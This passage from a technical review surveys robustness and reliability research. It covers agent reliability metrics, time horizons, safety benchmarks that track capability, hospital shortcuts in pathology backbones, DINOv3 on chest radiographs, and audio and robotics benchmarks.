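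The architecture makes this robustness possible, but Mamba has to learn it. Both networks had trained on corrupted prompts, and the theory requires the new outliers to resemble those seen in training. It also guarantees success only while the share of outliers stays below a limit. If test prompts are as long as training prompts, that limit equals the share in training. The results don't show that Mamba is more robust than the transformers people use, which have softmax attention and many layers. Li and colleagues note that large transformers of this kind can also handle outliers well with suitable training.

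A fixed-size summary may also be hard to use as a representation. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found that the raw final states of a pretrained Mamba with 130 million weights pointed in almost the same direction for unrelated sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A small classifier trained on these states to recognise grammatical sentences gave all 1,043 test sentences the same label. The model's ordinary outputs, which it computes from the states, did not have this problem, so the states probably still contained the information, but in a form that a simple classifier couldn't use.

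### Measuring reliability in agents

An agent can understand a request and still issue the wrong refund, or succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
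| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence is calibrated, separates successes from failures (AUROC), and has a low squared error (the Brier score) |
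| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs across five tasks. If one always solves the same three tasks and never solves the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other solves each task in three of five runs, its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second.

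Prompt robustness is accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. The overall score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

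The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. It ran every task five times and kept random sampling to a minimum where the models allowed it.

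Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to a reworded request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the newest models were generally no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

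### How far reliability follows accuracy

More accurate agents still tend to be more reliable. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, calculated from the scores of all 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
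| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The least accurate agent has high outcome consistency because it usually fails. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, is close to its maximum for all four agents and can hardly improve. Reliability therefore has less room to rise than accuracy, which makes its progress look smaller. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score closes. From the agent with 27.6% accuracy to the one with 80.0%, the gap shrinks by 72% for accuracy and about 38% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

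Rabanser and colleagues' metrics are only partly independent of accuracy, although they describe them as independent. If an agent always states a confidence equal to its average accuracy a, its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, yet its Brier-based score is 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. High accuracy also forces outcome consistency up. An agent that succeeds in 95% of all runs must have an average consistency of at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81.

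### Longer tasks at a fixed success rate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a given probability. METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%. A simple curve of this kind is

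chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is one hour, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If h grows to four hours, the chance of success on a one-hour task rises from 50% to 80%.

METR's time horizons have grown quickly, so newer models succeed more often at tasks of a given length. This fits the agent study, where average accuracy also rose. An 80% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that a model solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt, which gives an outcome consistency of 1, or that it solves each task on 80% of attempts, which gives 0.36. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can grow while agents remain inconsistent.

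How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, yet may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Safety measures that track capability

If a reliability score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They collected the results of 26 chat models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every benchmark on the same scale. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation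 between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues consider anything below 40% low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of user satisfaction, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability, so they measure much the same thing as an ordinary capability test. Static adversarial robustness, which is tested on a fixed set of difficult inputs instead of new attacks on each model, was also correlated with capability, but calibration was much less so.

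The agent study's results suggest that the finding on calibration may not carry over to agents, although the study measured different properties from this work and had no separate capability score. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration is about 0.85. Overconfidence may be one reason. If an agent always reports 80% confidence, its calibration error falls from 0.6 to zero as its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, even if it gets no better at judging which of its answers are right.

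A high correlation between accuracy and reliability doesn't show how much reliability improves. Agents can become more reliable as they become more accurate, but too slowly for unsupervised use.

### The part played by architecture

These comparisons of finished systems can't show how much of a change comes from architecture, because the models also differ in size and training, and developers often don't publish the details. Ren and colleagues found that the computation used in training predicted MT-Bench scores about as well as capability did, with a correlation of 79.8%. A company could therefore improve such a score by training a larger model of the same design. Rabanser and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable, but the difference may come from training alone.

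An agent also depends on the software around the model, which gives it tools, returns their output and controls when it tries again. Rabanser and colleagues used one such program for each benchmark and warn that another could give quite different results. Even small faults in the program can affect scores. While preparing the final version of the study, they found that the GAIA program had let agents reach files and websites containing the answers, and that a missing component had made them fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet.

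To attribute differences in reliability to architecture, researchers would need to train the competing designs under controlled conditions, run them in the same program, and repeat each task several times. The experiments on tokenisers, position encodings and Mamba come closer to controlled training, but mostly with models of about a billion weights or fewer. They also measure single abilities, such as answering a misspelt question, so it remains unknown how much these design choices affect an agent's consistency over a long task.

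## Do the gains hold outside web images and text?

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and text, which are abundant on the web. A hospital laboratory may have only a few thousand labelled images in two or three classes, and its data may shift because of a new scanner or a different dye. Pretrained backbones still help in such fields, but they can also learn features of the equipment that later cause a classifier to make errors.

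### Tissue slides that reveal their hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan. Stains and scanners differ between hospitals, so similar tissue can look different. Developers now often start from a backbone pretrained on large collections of unlabelled slides, usually with the self-supervised methods behind DINOv2 or DINOv3.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested what such backbones encode using 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on features from Phikon-v2 identified the cancer type for 83.0% of patches and the medical centre for 99.3%. With Virchow2, the figures were 78.6% and 95.7%.

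They also computed a robustness index by taking the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in feature space and dividing the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only backbone above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The hospital also influenced the errors. For the two cancer types with slides from all five hospitals, de Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to the wrong answer. If the hospital had no effect, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

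Kömen and colleagues later built a public benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its index leaves out neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the hospital, or neither:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and OS is the number with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. If SO is 30 and OS is 20, the index is 0.6. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 backbones scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Standardising the colours and correcting the features did not fully remove the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

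Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, point out that many images have no neighbours of either kind close by, so the index ignores them. On PathoROB's lymph node images, it covered only 10% to 46% of the images, depending on the backbone. They instead find the five nearest images of each kind, however far away, and compare their average distances:

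margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If d_OS is 0.3 and d_SO is 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means an image is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to similar tissue from elsewhere.

The table shows five of the 21 backbones tested on 20,400 lymph node images. The accuracies are for nearest-neighbour classifiers that predict either whether the tissue contains tumour or which hospital it came from.

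| Backbone | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Images with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary images) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L recognises tumours almost as well as Virchow2, but its features are organised mainly by hospital. Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on ordinary images, as a control. It has the lowest tumour accuracy of all the models, but a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology backbones.

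Pretraining on similar images helped with diagnosis but not always with robustness. One likely reason is that two crops of the same slide share a stain and scanner as well as tissue, so a network can match them using any of the three.

### What this does to a diagnosis

Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees, from not at all to perfectly. They measured the average drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above guessing. For example, if guessing gives 50% and accuracy falls from 90% to an average of 86%, the drop is 4/40, or 10%. On images from familiar hospitals, backbones with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. On images from new sources, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85. They may be weaker because a new hospital can cause errors unrelated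 to the shortcut.

Four backbones that encode whole slides showed similar problems on prostate biopsies. On familiar sources, the average loss in accuracy ranged from 6.5% for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. On new sources, Prov-GigaPath's accuracy was 54.8% even when the training data contained no hospital shortcut, so it could not fall much further.

These results agree with the earlier finding that pretraining doesn't correct a bias in the labelled data. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness here either. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested how 306 classifiers that detect a genetic marker in tumours performed under simulated changes to the standard stain. The correlation between ordinary performance and robustness had a magnitude of only 0.28, so ordinary performance accounted for about 8% of the variation in robustness. But 300 of the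 classifiers used one of three backbones, so this is weak evidence about differences between backbones.

The choice of pretraining data seems to matter in pathology, as it did for CLIP. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compares 19 backbones on 31 tasks, with classifiers trained on one large collection and tested on patients from others. CONCH, which learned from images and text, had the highest average AUROC, followed by Virchow2. CONCH's lead was smaller when labelled data were scarce. The paper concludes that the diversity of pretraining data matters more than its volume.

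Fine-tuning can reduce the influence of the hospital when it is designed to. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) adapted ten backbones to be less sensitive to stains and scanners. Their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On the lymph node images, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.019 to 0.702, although the fine-tuning data included no images from the five hospitals. The older Phikon reached only 0.244.

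This robustness did not reduce accuracy. The average score on slide-level tasks rose from 54.9% to 56.6%, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in overall performance, but that figure is based on the models' rankings and makes these modest gains look larger. They also evaluated their own method, so independent tests at more hospitals would be useful.

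### DINOv3 on chest radiographs

DINOv3 clearly outperformed DINOv2 on shifted versions of ImageNet, but its advantage on chest radiographs depends on image size. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets with 816,183 radiographs. They fine-tuned all the weights of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, starting from different pretrained weights, none of which had been trained on medical images.

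The table gives the average AUROC over the findings in each dataset, in per cent, so guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | ViT, DINOv2, 224 pixels | ViT, DINOv3, 224 pixels | ViT, DINOv2, 512 pixels | ViT, DINOv3, 512 pixels | ConvNeXt, DINOv3, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| PadChest | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
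| CheXpert | 80.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 80.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| UKA-CXR | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 73.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

At 224 × 224 pixels, DINOv2 matched or slightly outperformed DINOv3 on five of the six adult datasets, and the average difference was close to zero. At 512 × 512, DINOv3 scored higher on all six, by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

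Shrinking a radiograph can remove detail that a better backbone would use. If the original is 2,048 pixels wide, a spot 40 pixels across shrinks to about 4 pixels at the lower resolution and 10 at the higher one. The higher resolution helped most with small spots and with findings that depend on a clear boundary, but made little difference to large structures. Going to 1,024 × 1,024 brought a significant gain in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and training took several times as long.

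The children's radiographs showed no benefit from DINOv3. This may be a real difference between children and adults, but the test set had only 1,397 images and each score had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as those in adults.

The amount of labelled data may also matter. At 512 pixels, the Vision Transformer gained 3.9 points from starting with DINOv3 instead of supervised ImageNet training on VinDr-CXR, which has 15,000 training images. It gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points on the other adult datasets, which have about 78,000 to 153,000. ConvNeXt-B showed no such pattern, gaining at most 0.9 points on any adult dataset. This would fit the transformer's greater need for data, but the datasets also differ in their findings and in how they were labelled.

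On radiographs, the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 with a frozen backbone performed worse than fully fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million weights. Low-rank adaptation lowered AUROC by 1.3 to 5.1 points compared with full fine-tuning. Features learned from web images evidently need substantial changes to suit radiographs, at least when many labelled radiographs are available.

Most of these tests used new patients from the same datasets, so they measure ordinary performance more than robustness. DINOv3's advantage at 512 pixels persisted when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested the models at other institutions, but it reversed when labels were wrong. With 40% of the VinDr-CXR labels corrupted, the Vision Transformer's AUROC fell from 90.3 to 77.9 with DINOv3, and from 86.4 to 80.7 with ImageNet pretraining. Models with a better average AUROC can also do worse on some groups of patients,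 as the search for hidden subsets of chest X-rays showed.

Medical pretraining can still help if it is broad enough. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) compared 15 frozen backbones on breast X-rays from outside the training source. Two models trained on mammograms with text did best overall, and DINOv3 was competitive without any medical training. Continuing to pretrain a backbone on a single mammography dataset did not improve results on outside data, perhaps because one dataset adds too little variety to prepare it for other hospitals' images.

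### Tables of records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks with two possible outcomes, using tables of personal or medical records. Models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data, with a correlation of 0.81. No model did consistently better than the baseline methods, which matches the disappointing results of specialised methods on images.

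Much of the remaining variation came from changes in how common each outcome was. Together with ordinary accuracy, these changes accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For example, suppose a model detects 60% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. If 40% have it, the accuracy falls to 81%, although the model's accuracy within each group is unchanged.

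This kind of change is an in-support shift, and pretraining helped little with such shifts in images. Methods designed to handle changing outcome frequencies did not close the gap on these tables either. However, the 99% figure combines all 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others on both kinds of data, so it doesn't show that the models for any one task would lie that close to a line.

### Sounds with misleading backgrounds

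In a recording, the background overlaps with the sound of interest, so a system can't crop the background out as it might in a photograph. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a siren, with the background 8 decibels quieter, or at roughly 40% of the main sound's amplitude. Annotators checked 50,116 five-second mixtures for problems such as an inaudible background, and the final benchmark contains 16,378.

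A classifier gets one or five labelled recordings of each new class and must then label others. Each class keeps the same backgrounds in the ordinary test, but in the shifted test its backgrounds change and may be ones that previously appeared with another class.

A common method averages the features of each class's labelled examples and assigns a new recording to the class with the nearest average. Suppose the first feature is +1 for coughs and −1 for pigs, and the second is +1.5 for sirens and −1.5 for vacuum cleaners. If the labelled coughs all have sirens in the background and the pigs all have vacuum cleaners, the class averages are (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). A cough recorded with a vacuum cleaner has features (1, −1.5), so it is 3 from the cough average but only 2 from the pig average, and the classifier labels it a pig. If the backbone gave the background half as much weight, the distances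 would be 1.5 and 2, and the classifier would correctly label it a cough.

The hospital margin compares the same two distances. In both cases, the backbone can contain the right information and still place an input closer to the wrong class.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that many methods that were similarly accurate on the ordinary test differed greatly when the backgrounds changed, and many lost much of their accuracy. Large pretrained audio models had the same weakness when used as frozen backbones, so a lack of capacity can't explain it. The researchers also repeated the tests without backgrounds to check that the backgrounds were the main source of the shortcut.

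As with images, pretraining did not remove the bias in the labelled examples. Having so few examples makes this worse, because if all five coughs come with sirens, nothing in the examples shows that the siren is irrelevant. The pairings are artificial, though, and backgrounds in everyday recordings may not match the classes so closely.

### Robots in changed scenes

A robot that learns from camera images to pick up objects may fail when someone moves a lamp or leaves another object on the table. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested 15 pretrained vision models on ten tasks in two simulated environments, changing the lighting and surface textures and adding distracting objects.

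Earlier work had favoured pretraining on videos of people handling objects, because these resemble the robot's task. Burns and colleagues found that backbones designed for manipulation did not necessarily perform well after even subtle changes to the scene. Among Vision Transformers, how well the network separated objects from their surroundings was a strong predictor of success, though it had not been trained to do this.

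This fits the earlier finding that encoding each object separately helps when backgrounds are misleading. It also shows that pretraining that resembles the task is not enough if it leaves a network sensitive to lighting and texture. But Burns and colleagues compared existing models, so another property of those networks might explain both their ability to separate objects and their robustness.

The choice of features from a backbone also affects how well a robot performs. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compared seven visual encoders in two simulators and on a real robot. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 can each supply one vector for the whole image or a grid of vectors for its parts. The grid worked consistently better in both familiar and changed scenes, perhaps because a single vector loses details of where objects are. A robot needs those details to grasp objects, though an image classifier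 can often do without them.
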